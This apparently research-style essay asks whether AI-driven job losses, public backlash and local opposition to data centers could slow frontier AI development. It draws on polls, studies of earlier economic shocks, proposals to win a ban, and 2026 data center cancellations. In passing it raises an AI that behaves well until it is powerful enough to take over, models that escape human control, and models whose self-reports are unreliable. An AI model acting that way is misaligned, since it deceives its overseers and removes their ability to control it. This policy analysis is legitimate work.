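These results are compatible with METR's. A lab could work twice as fast because AI does the coding and runs well-specified experiments, even if people still supply most of the good ideas. Two case studies and one invented method are also a small sample, and newer models keep appearing.

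AI also still struggles with ordinary jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Even the upper estimate of displacement above was only a sixth of the way to the threshold.

By December 2026, AI had probably changed the pace of research at Anthropic more than it had changed employment across the US. This is evidence against Erdil and Barnett, who expect mass job loss to come before automated AI research. They could still be right if the last research tasks prove so hard that AI displaces millions of other workers before it can do them.

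### Research speeding up while hiring shrinks

AI could partly automate AI research during the same years that employers quietly hire fewer people. The evidence from 2026 fits this overlap better than it fits either mass job loss or automated AI research clearly coming first.

Partial automation of AI research might be enough to close the window. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. The company has already reached this limit, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. But the limit can be high. If people did a tenth of the original work at their old speed and AI did the rest instantly, research would go ten times as fast. People would still have a role in every decision, though they might have little time to think about each one.

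Because reduced hiring is hard to notice, a backlash over jobs could begin before AI research is automated but stay weak until a recession brought layoffs. Whether the backlash grew strong in time might then depend more on the business cycle than on AI.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) gives a reason to expect more warning. Reed argues that AI gets good at things it can practise, and that most practical skills leave no record to practise on. The internet has plenty of code but little that shows step by step how people negotiate a deal or run a company. Even after automating AI research, AI would need to work throughout the economy to learn such skills. If so, it would spread through many workplaces before it could outdo people at everything.

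But AI might not need to be better at everything to escape human control. Hacking and AI research both consist largely of writing code, which AI can practise inside a data center. Reed's argument suggests that AI is less likely to suddenly surpass humans in every field, but it is less reassuring about an AI that is very good at attacking computers and mediocre at running a business.

The 80,000 Hours article describes a slower path as quite likely. AI's abilities would remain uneven for years. It would bring in money and scientific discoveries but lack long-term planning, until the last obstacles were overcome in the 2030s and AI research accelerated rapidly. Society would have longer to prepare, and workers longer to organise, but the article warns that the final acceleration might then happen in a world with more intense conflict.

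### Signs of which comes first

Some evidence would shift the balance between these possibilities:

- AI takes over research tasks that require judgement. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how much AI automates each, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (with little or no human involvement). High ratings for choosing which experiments to run would mean more than high ratings for writing code. The ratings are subjective, and AI researchers might not need some of the tasks at all, such as writing memos.
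- AI makes discoveries it could not have copied. If models began to match new human methods in tests like Owen and Bye's, research would be close to going first. The tests need methods published after the models' training, and people have to check the results because the models' own reports are unreliable.
- Progress continues when compute stops growing. A chip shortage that barely slowed a laboratory's algorithms would suggest a high elasticity of substitution, and so a weak bottleneck. Outsiders would need the laboratory's records to separate this from the delayed benefit of earlier experiments.
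- Laboratories use much better models than they sell. Automated AI research could then advance with tools that no other employer has, which would widen the gap between progress in the laboratory and job losses outside it. A small gap would let the two advance together.
- Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI start losing jobs faster than other workers. If this happened across many industries while models still failed at open-ended research, it would support Erdil and Barnett's order.

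Companies' warning thresholds can help, but the warning may come late. According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires that capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it might be about to meet this threshold, but Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that it already had.

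In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed an earlier judgement by Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared in November, almost four months later. If progress keeps accelerating, a delay of that length would cover a growing share of the time left. The tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

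## How job losses become political demands

Job losses do not slow AI by themselves. They change policy only if people notice that work is disappearing, blame AI for it, organise, and agree on something to demand from a government. Even if the government meets the demand, this may do nothing for alignment, because much of what workers might ask for would not restrict AI laboratories.

### What workers could demand

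Workers who lose out to AI could make three kinds of demand:

- Compensation makes up for lost income, for example through unemployment insurance, a basic income or a shorter working week.
- Limits on workplace use restrict how employers can apply AI. Examples are a tax on replacing workers with machines and a right to have a person review an automated decision.
- Limits on development restrict the building of more capable AI, for example through a moratorium (a temporary legal ban) on large training runs.

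Only limits on AI development directly delay the point at which AI could escape human control. Compensation for lost jobs might bring that point closer by making people more willing to accept rapid automation. With limits on workplace use, AI companies would lose some customers and could eventually have less to spend on research, but they could still use their best models internally to build better ones.

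The size of a movement is therefore a poor predictor of how it will affect the time available for alignment work. A million people marching for a basic income might delay frontier AI less than a small lobby that persuaded a government to license training runs.

### Noticing the loss and blaming AI

Americans increasingly expect AI to take jobs. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults, and 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a 37-country survey in which pessimists about jobs also outnumbered optimists. The US was the third most pessimistic country, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

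The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% the next summer. It has barely moved since and was again 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). This suggests that lost work is not the main cause of the worry, which would otherwise have kept growing as employers hired fewer young people.

Adults under 30 may be an exception. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, for the first time, a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited about AI. However, their concern has only caught up with that of most older groups.

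These polls can mislead because their questions mention AI, so respondents don't have to work out for themselves why they were laid off or turned down for a job. A person can expect AI to destroy jobs over 20 years and still blame their own unemployment on immigration, a bad manager or the president.

Many people want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, though not to stop it.

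It is less clear that jobs are the reason. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose biggest worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. But it also reports that the risk of AI evading human control had become a more pressing concern, and that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

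Limits on AI development may depend more on whether voters have anyone to vote for than on which worry moves them. Only 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

### Where the anger went in earlier shocks

People who lose work to an economic change don't always oppose it. The best-studied recent case of such a change is competition from China, whose share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. Many US factories that made competing goods shrank or closed.

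In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) examined how growing imports from China affected US politics between 2000 and 2016. They measured each local labour market's exposure by the industries that employed people there, and isolated the import growth that came from China's growing capacity to export rather than from changes in American demand. They then matched the labour markets to congressional districts, 432 according to Benevit's *What are the political consequences of the growing exposure to imports*.

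Households in the more exposed places switched towards Fox News, and campaign money there came increasingly from donors on the left and right but not from moderates. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those without one became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both. Republicans gained overall because far more districts have a white majority. Autor and colleagues call the evidence strong but not definitive.

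Some of the anger was directed at the cause of the job losses. Autor and colleagues cite a study by Feigenbaum and Hall, which found that import competition increased support in Congress for protectionist trade bills. The effect was about twice as large in competitive districts as in safe ones. But economic shocks may also make people identify more strongly with a racial or national group, and politicians can win votes by inflaming those divisions. In one economic model, this leads people who lose from globalisation to demand more protection from trade and less redistribution of income. If AI had the same effect, workers might prefer restrictions on AI to compensation, though they might also direct much of their anger at other groups.

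The political response took years. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Autor and colleagues found Republican gains in every congressional election from 2010 to 2016. With a similar lag, a political response to AI would probably come too late to affect the time available for alignment work.

Industrial robots are a closer comparison in one respect, because workers lose their jobs to machines. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studies voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a bad measure of exposure, since someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop. So the paper estimates which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread, and combines this with how easily machines could do that work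 and how fast the country was adopting robots.

Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for nativism, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. Bocconi University summarises their work as showing that people who lose from automation and people who lose from globalisation tend to vote in similar ways.

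These parties are known much more for opposing immigration than for opposing robots, so the finding is evidence that automation can change elections without producing any demand to restrict it. AI may have a different effect, because it has so far affected young office workers more than factory workers, and the two groups may vote differently when they lose out.

### Organising

Chinese competition hit particular industries and towns, so its effects were easy to recognise and therefore politically important. Young people who never get hired because of AI are harder to organise, because they share no workplace, employer or union.

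Losing out to machines may also make people less inclined to organise. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. Such people might cast a protest vote, but they seem less likely to join a campaign for a particular law, which needs members who think the campaign could succeed.

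Unions could do some of the organising, but they have been in decline. Stanig suspected this was partly why the reaction to automation in Europe took a right-wing form, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right*. At the time, he and his colleagues were collecting data on union membership to test the idea.

Protest votes and unfavourable polls can both grow without any organisation behind them. Unions or professional associations spending money to influence AI policy would be a more useful sign that job losses are becoming political demands, especially if they asked for more than protection for their own members.

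### What voters and parliaments ask for

Public support for some AI regulation is already broad. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey, begun in 2024, of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including the US, the UK, Germany and South Korea. In every country a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK.

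The survey also included an experiment in which people said how strictly governments should regulate AI at work under different assumptions about jobs and profits. They wanted the strictest rules when AI destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable. Support for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the assumptions about jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum.

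This suggests that many people object less to automation itself than to automation that brings no benefit in return. Companies and governments could therefore weaken a backlash by creating jobs, or perhaps by convincingly promising to. The experiment concerned AI at work, so it is weak evidence about whether people would restrict the training of new models. A separate survey of more than 27,000 EU citizens also concerned the workplace, and around three-quarters thought rules for AI there were important, according to Table.Media's *AI in the workplace* (2025).

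Politicians have responded quite differently than these surveys might suggest. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 that used words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI to work. The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. Its judgments of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

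Speeches about AI and work are becoming more common but are still rare. AI speeches rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. These figures imply that the share of all speeches that dealt with both AI and work tripled, from about 0.2% to about 0.6%.

The table gives the responses speakers proposed, as a share of all the responses that Chueri and Törnberg recorded.

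| Response | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Worker voice, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, reduced working time | 2.3% |

More than half of the proposals would encourage AI. Few would provide compensation, which Chueri and Törnberg expected because there was not yet a large group of clear losers to demand it. They think visible job losses could change this.

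The "regulation and restriction" category combines limits on using AI at work with limits on developing it, so its 21.8% share overstates support for slowing AI. When Chueri and Törnberg grouped these speeches by topic, 36.1% were about copyright and protecting creative work and the media, 27.2% about protecting workers from displacement, and 23.7% about regulation compatible with innovation. The remaining 13.0% covered platform work, human oversight and the use of algorithms to manage staff. None of these topics is about training frontier models. Copyright may lead the list because writers and performers already had organisations and legal rights to defend. If so, organising matters a lot in turning job losses into political demands.

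The study could still miss some calls to restrict AI development. It would not count a speech about superintelligence that never mentioned work, and its data end five months before the leaders of AI companies began calling for a slowdown.

A backlash against AI may not slow it. If workers displaced by AI turn to the radical right, as workers exposed to robots did, they may strengthen parties that want faster adoption. In speeches that took a clear view of AI, radical-right parties sounded like the mainstream right, which presented it as an opportunity 80% to 86% of the time. About nine in ten such speeches by the radical left described AI as a threat to workers, and these parties mostly favoured regulation.

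Those parties could change their position. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that radical-right voters were as sensitive to AI's effects on jobs as anyone else, and they see a split emerging between the populist right and the big technology companies. But winning power may make a party more favourable to AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties viewed AI more favourably than opposition parties did, although they did not show that taking office was the cause.

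In the US, where restrictions on development would matter most, speeches mostly described AI as an opportunity. Senator Bernie Sanders was among the exceptions, and he turned fear about jobs into a demand to limit development. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centers.

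By December 2026, people had come to believe that AI would take jobs, and many wanted it to slow down. There was much less evidence that displaced workers were organising, and most politicians who linked AI to work wanted more AI. Regulation was also loosening in some places. An EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed several obligations for high-risk AI systems.

### Using unrest to win a ban

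In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose that people worried about AI use anger over lost jobs to win an international ban on frontier AI research. Their proposal includes temporary moratoria that would give safety researchers more time. They say reliable alignment or control would ultimately be much better than a blanket ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred are responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argued that preventing small AI accidents could be counterproductive because those accidents might persuade the public to support a ban. They doubt that accidents would have this effect. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous AI might also give no warning if it behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over.

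Mass job loss, they argue, is more likely and harder to dismiss. If AI replaced workers quickly, many would be unemployed while they searched for work or retrained. Some would see no point in retraining for jobs that AI might soon take too. Unions could turn workers' anger into a demand to freeze AI before it took more jobs, and small businesses and employers' organisations might join them if they also stood to lose. Because workers in many countries would face the same threat, unions could press their governments for a global ban. As a side effect, the ban would protect people from extremely powerful AI.

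Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses become political demands only if the losses are rapid. When displacement is gradual, new industries absorb some workers and politicians calm others with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time may also blame themselves for failing to learn new skills.

The 11-country experiment gives this some support, since people wanted much weaker rules when AI also created jobs. The evidence from trade is less encouraging. Chinese competition was a fairly rapid shock that caused lasting job losses, but it pushed American voters towards nationalism and protection from foreign competitors, whereas a global ban would need workers in rival countries to cooperate.

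Sterri and Skjelbred accept that if only rapid job losses mobilise people, supporters of a ban might have to encourage automation in the short run. Those supporters might also have to oppose measures that soften its effects, such as job protections, taxes on using AI or a basic income.

The obvious objection to this strategy is that it may be wrong to allow serious harm to workers to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that it is ethically dubious, but consider it better than allowing dangerous accidents. Society normally lets firms replace workers with machines if they follow fair procedures, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

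This reply is not very convincing. Automation may be acceptable because of its later benefits, but the strategy aims to stop AI before many of those benefits arrive. The strategy also involves opposing help for the people it harms, which an employer who automates a job doesn't have to do.

Mass unemployment could also increase other risks. Sterri and Skjelbred describe three ways:

- More people with technical skills might become willing to use AI to commit atrocities.
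- Economic instability could bring authoritarian movements to power, which would make international cooperation on AI less likely.
- Tension within and between countries could raise the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

The risk from authoritarian movements bears most directly on the plan, since it could destroy the cooperation a global ban requires.

An alternative would be to slow automation to avoid the unrest. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that this would have little support before workers felt a clear threat, and that a ban on deploying AI would not stop research. Investors could keep funding more capable models while they lobbied against the ban. When it ended, companies might release far more powerful systems all at once, which would be more dangerous than testing them gradually in the real world. This is a serious argument against limiting workplace use alone, since such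 limits could delay the public's warning about AI while development continued.

The plan would also be hard to carry out, because campaigners who had encouraged automation would have trouble presenting themselves as the workers' allies. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some people could encourage automation while others built the coalition against it. They don't know whether this could be kept secret, and publishing the idea in a journal probably made that harder.

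Another objection is that the revolt would come too late, because companies face more obstacles in automating the economy than in developing dangerous models. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that frontier models need enormous investment, which will stop unless earlier models make money. Companies would therefore have to sell AI widely, and rapid automation would probably come before models that could threaten humanity.

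Laboratories do need income, but investors also fund them on the basis of expected profits, and a product can earn money by helping workers rather than replacing them. By 2026 investors had already funded models that seemed to be speeding up AI research, without any mass job loss.

Even a successful ban could hurt alignment. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a movement against automation might stigmatise or ban alignment research because such research could lead to more capable AI. In the best case, unions would learn to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, and alignment would keep improving while the most capable systems did not advance.

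### Making AI research shameful

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, suggested in 2023 that a backlash might slow AI even without new laws. If people came to see AI research as evil, researchers would lose friends, partners and status, and many would move to other well-paid technical work. Miller thought AI researchers would be especially vulnerable to this stigma because they were used to admiration. Investors and suppliers would also avoid the field to protect their reputations.

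He guessed that unemployment caused by AI would provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years, and he expected sexual and violent uses of AI to be triggers too. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs would be educated, politically active and free to organise, and some would have savings to live on. He argued that laws could follow, because governments find it easier to ban something people already consider immoral.

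Stigma would avoid some of the difficulties described above because it needs no parliamentary majority and would affect development directly, by taking away researchers and money.

One reader of Miller's essay objected that the same reasoning would have predicted bans on the internet and video games. The reader also pointed out that AI offers enormous profits, runs on computers that every industry needs, and is harder to define than something like human cloning. Miller answered that the benefits of very advanced AI were speculative and that people would stop believing in them once AI became shameful. That answer is less persuasive now that AI earns companies a lot of money.

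Another reader expected at least one country to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. Miller replied that the US was the only significant competitor, so it was up to American companies to stop. That reply looks much weaker now. When Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI in 2026, Chinese officials called it an attempt to contain their country's AI development, according to Sacchi and Buzzelli.

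A third reader doubted that public outrage would be targeted or coordinated enough to make much difference, because it would probably be a response to misuse of ordinary AI products, while most of the danger lay elsewhere. Outrage over job losses could be misdirected in the same way if people shamed a company that replaced its call center with AI but ignored the laboratory that trained the model.

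Stigma could also deter mostly conscientious researchers, leaving AI development to people who care less about safety. A reader who defended Miller thought moral concerns were already slowing AI, because many talented people who feared extinction had chosen not to work on capabilities. Much alignment research also happens inside the companies that build frontier models, and an angry public might not distinguish alignment researchers from their colleagues.

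## What opposition to data centers does to computing capacity

In 2026 the best-organised opposition to AI in the United States was to the data centers where companies train and run models. Neighbours of a proposed site share a water supply, an electricity company and a town council, so they can find each other much more easily than rejected job applicants can. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, the number of active opposition groups more than doubled, across 49 states.

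Groups that oppose data centers could slow AI without persuading anyone about AI policy, because every frontier laboratory needs more compute. But blocking a data center delays a model only if the laboratory can neither get the same compute elsewhere nor manage with less.

### The revolt of 2026

In November 2026, voters approved restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Ohio held 21 of the votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners for backing a Meta data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

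Many of the measures stopped short of a ban. Six cities voted to ban data centers outright, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Midterm Backlash Against AI Data Centers* (2026).

ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 favoured stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and 12 favoured bans or moratoriums.

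It is less clear how many votes the issue changed. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but ABC News says data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters. Candidates' behaviour is probably better evidence. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed any moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

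Some states acted before the election:

- New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers in July. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, describe fears in the industry that other states would copy it.
- On 3 August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused new connections to the state's main electricity grid until officials had audited the planned data centers. He gave grid reliability as the reason, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits, as Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*.
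- Maine's House came within one vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year, and legislators in 13 other states proposed moratoriums.

Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium.

Congress has done much less. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. The act would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to cover the cost of the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). A state that adopted this requirement would charge data centers more without limiting their number.

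### What would satisfy the opponents

People who vote against the same data center may want different things. The table groups their complaints by what a company or government could offer in return.

| Complaint | What might settle it | Likely effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Data centers pay for their own power and grid upgrades | Higher cost |
| Water shortages | Cooling that uses less water, or a wetter site | Higher cost or a move |
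| Loss of land and local control | A local veto, or a different site | A move |
| Tax breaks | Ending the exemptions | Higher cost |
| Few good local jobs | Rules on hiring and union labour | Higher cost, perhaps slower building |
| Fear of AI or of losing work to it | Limits on AI itself | Less compute |

Most of the campaign was about complaints that could be settled with money. In Georgia, anger about electricity bills helped Democrats take control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). In Texas, ranchers worried about water, and the incoming senator wanted to end a tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

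Hinojosa's conditions for lifting a moratorium are similar. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she wants developers to use union labour and stop signing non-disclosure agreements. Stanciuc adds that the moratorium would last until Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. None of these conditions would limit how a company uses its chips.

Companies have started to offer terms. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers.

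Payments may not be enough everywhere. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and several Ohio restrictions passed with more than 70% of the vote. Some of those voters may dislike AI itself. Representative Greg Casar called the revolt "just the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". But people may oppose a data center for other reasons, so these results are weak evidence that they would support limits on training models.

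### How much capacity opponents have stopped

Developers cancelled at least $260 billion of data center investment in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of that was cancelled in the third quarter. Roughly $1 trillion of investment faced meaningful opposition, and about half of the projects that faced it in 2026 were cancelled.

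Other trackers give very different totals. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the third-quarter total at $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure. The tracker Relae counted 16 stopped projects that quarter, twice as many as in the second (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Relae therefore counted about eight in the second quarter, while Data Center Watch counted 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. Data Center Watch includes delayed projects, which explains at least some of the gap.

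Dollar totals are also a poor measure of compute. Heatmap found that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so its total is probably too low. The disclosed figures may not all cover the same costs. Meta's 1.4 GW data center in Piqua, for example, has a stated cost of $1 billion, which almost certainly excludes the chips.

Cancelled gigawatts can also overstate the loss of computing capacity, because companies propose far more than they will build. If a town blocks a project that would never have found a tenant, computing capacity does not fall. In August the Texas grid faced an estimated 474 GW of connection requests, according to Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026), about seven times the data center capacity Goldman Sachs expected the whole country to have at the end of 2026. *Efforts to curb data center speculation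 gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special electricity charges and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects.

Meanwhile, US data center capacity grew by nearly 30% between January and late November 2026, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* agrees that the cancellations and moratoriums are real, but reports that construction starts are still rising sharply.

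Goldman Sachs's forecasts of US data center capacity give a rough idea of the delay. In October the bank raised its forecast for the end of 2026 by 5 GW to 64 GW and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 GW to 90 GW, according to 东方财富网's *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈* (2026). At the new forecast's rate of growth, capacity would reach the old 2027 figure of 95 GW a little over two months late. Opposition may explain only part of the cut.

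The October forecast came before the election. Goldman has since estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Thomas (2026) gives a similar estimate in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, but expects pauses in some large markets rather than the end of the boom. In late November Goldman still thought another 52 GW could come online in 2028, though it said new policies might moderate growth.

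### Whether the delay reaches frontier training

Texas is the most important case because about a quarter of America's planned AI construction is there. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that Abbott's first pause could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). The pause put 20% of all planned US capacity at risk of delay, and the risk grows the longer it lasts (Walton, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, 2026).

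Two of the Texas sites matter directly to frontier laboratories. Stargate Frontier will draw 1.82 GW, and Nexus Hubbard, meant mostly for Anthropic, is planned at 6.4 GW. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Texas Blue Wave Could Stall AI Data Center* (2026) says Nexus Hubbard is the second-largest data center under construction in the US.

Both were under construction before the election, so they are probably less exposed than projects that haven't broken ground. But very large sites open in stages, and later stages may need new permits or grid connections. The pause could delay about 300 large data centers, but many others fall outside Abbott's first order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). No single state office decides whether a project goes ahead, and some local officials may resist statewide limits.

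A project waiting for approval could lose about ten months if the pause runs from August 2026 until the Texas legislature finishes its session in mid-2027, and much more if the legislature passes no law. Either way, the laboratory would be delayed only at that site.

AI labs have several ways to limit the effects of opposition to data centers. In *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, Epoch AI expects companies to spread large AI workloads over more data centers to reduce the power each one needs. Epoch AI also concludes that training runs could grow faster than the world's installed AI computing capacity, because a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of that capacity at the time.

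A laboratory can't take over its rivals' chips, so one that depended on a single delayed site could fall behind even if the world had plenty of compute. Epoch AI expected the power needed for frontier AI to grow about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that lost a fifth of its planned power would be three or four months behind schedule, and one that lost half would be about eleven months behind.

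The effect on AI progress could be proportionally larger or smaller than the loss of electrical power. Epoch AI calls compute scaling the key to AI progress. A shortage would slow research less if researchers could easily substitute for chips, but the elasticity of substitution between them is unsettled.

### Whether building moves elsewhere

A developer turned away in Texas can try another state. More than half of planned capacity is outside the states that Goldman expects to add restrictions, and fewer voters may object to water use in a wetter state than in dry Texas. But a developer that moves has to find land, power and local support again. *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers in Texas used to skip seeking local support, but now have to ask for a community's permission.

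Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. Developers blocked in one state may therefore find that other states have restrictions too. A few local bans would mostly move construction elsewhere, but bans in many states at once would leave developers competing for the remaining sites.

Building abroad has similar limits. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that jurisdictions around the world already have moratoriums, and that power shortages are delaying even more projects. American laboratories could still rent capacity in countries that want the investment. Newsroom America cites a South China Morning Post report that the US election results could boost China's AI ambitions. If so, opposition in the US would slow some laboratories while their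 foreign competitors caught up.

### What a laboratory gives up first

A laboratory short of compute has to divide what it has among training, research and customers. There is little public data on how it would do this. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example of how a company might disclose its allocation. The example assigns 64% of compute to capabilities research, 19% to customers, 4% to classifiers that block misuse and 4% to other research, which includes safety.

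Suppose a laboratory with this split lost a tenth of its compute. It could spare capabilities research by cutting the compute that serves customers by about half, or it could cut capabilities research by about a sixth. Ending all safety research would make up less than half of the loss, so protecting alignment experiments would take little compute. But they are also easy to cut, because they bring in no revenue and don't help the company win a race.

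Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A shortage would let companies charge more for each chip's work, which would make using chips to serve customers more attractive compared with using them for research. This might slow progress in capabilities, but a laboratory could also spend the extra revenue on more chips.

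Some alignment work would continue during a shortage, because experiments like those that Claude agents ran in 2026 need little compute. Experiments on the newest and largest models need far more, and the behaviour of those models matters most. A shortage could therefore shift alignment research towards small models, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

### An effective brake or an added cost

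There is a good case that opposition to data centers has been the most effective way to slow AI so far. It has stopped real projects and persuaded both Republican and Democratic politicians to pause construction. It doesn't require rival laboratories to trust each other. A town can refuse a zoning change in an evening, and local groups can keep fighting after national politicians lose interest.

But the length of any delay depends on how much compute is lost. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. In their example, the cap would cut research compute by roughly three-quarters. The cancellations so far give no indication that local opposition has reduced any frontier laboratory's compute by a comparable share.

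The delay may also come too late. Most of the data centers that communities rejected at the planning stage in 2026 would probably not have opened until 2028 or later. If Amodei is right that dangerous AI swarms could arrive within a year, those data centers would have made little difference. Opposition matters more if progress is slower and the time for alignment work extends into the 2030s.

Some of the slowdown may come from financing problems rather than local opposition. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that AI shares fell before the election because investors doubted that revenue would match spending. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Financing cuts after a crash could stop many of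 the projects that face local opposition, and developers might blame the opposition because that is less embarrassing than admitting they lost funding.

By December 2026, opposition to data centers had probably done more to raise costs and change where companies build them than to slow frontier training. The moratoriums of 2027 could change this, especially if Texas keeps its pause and other large states adopt their own.

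Better evidence of a real slowdown would include:

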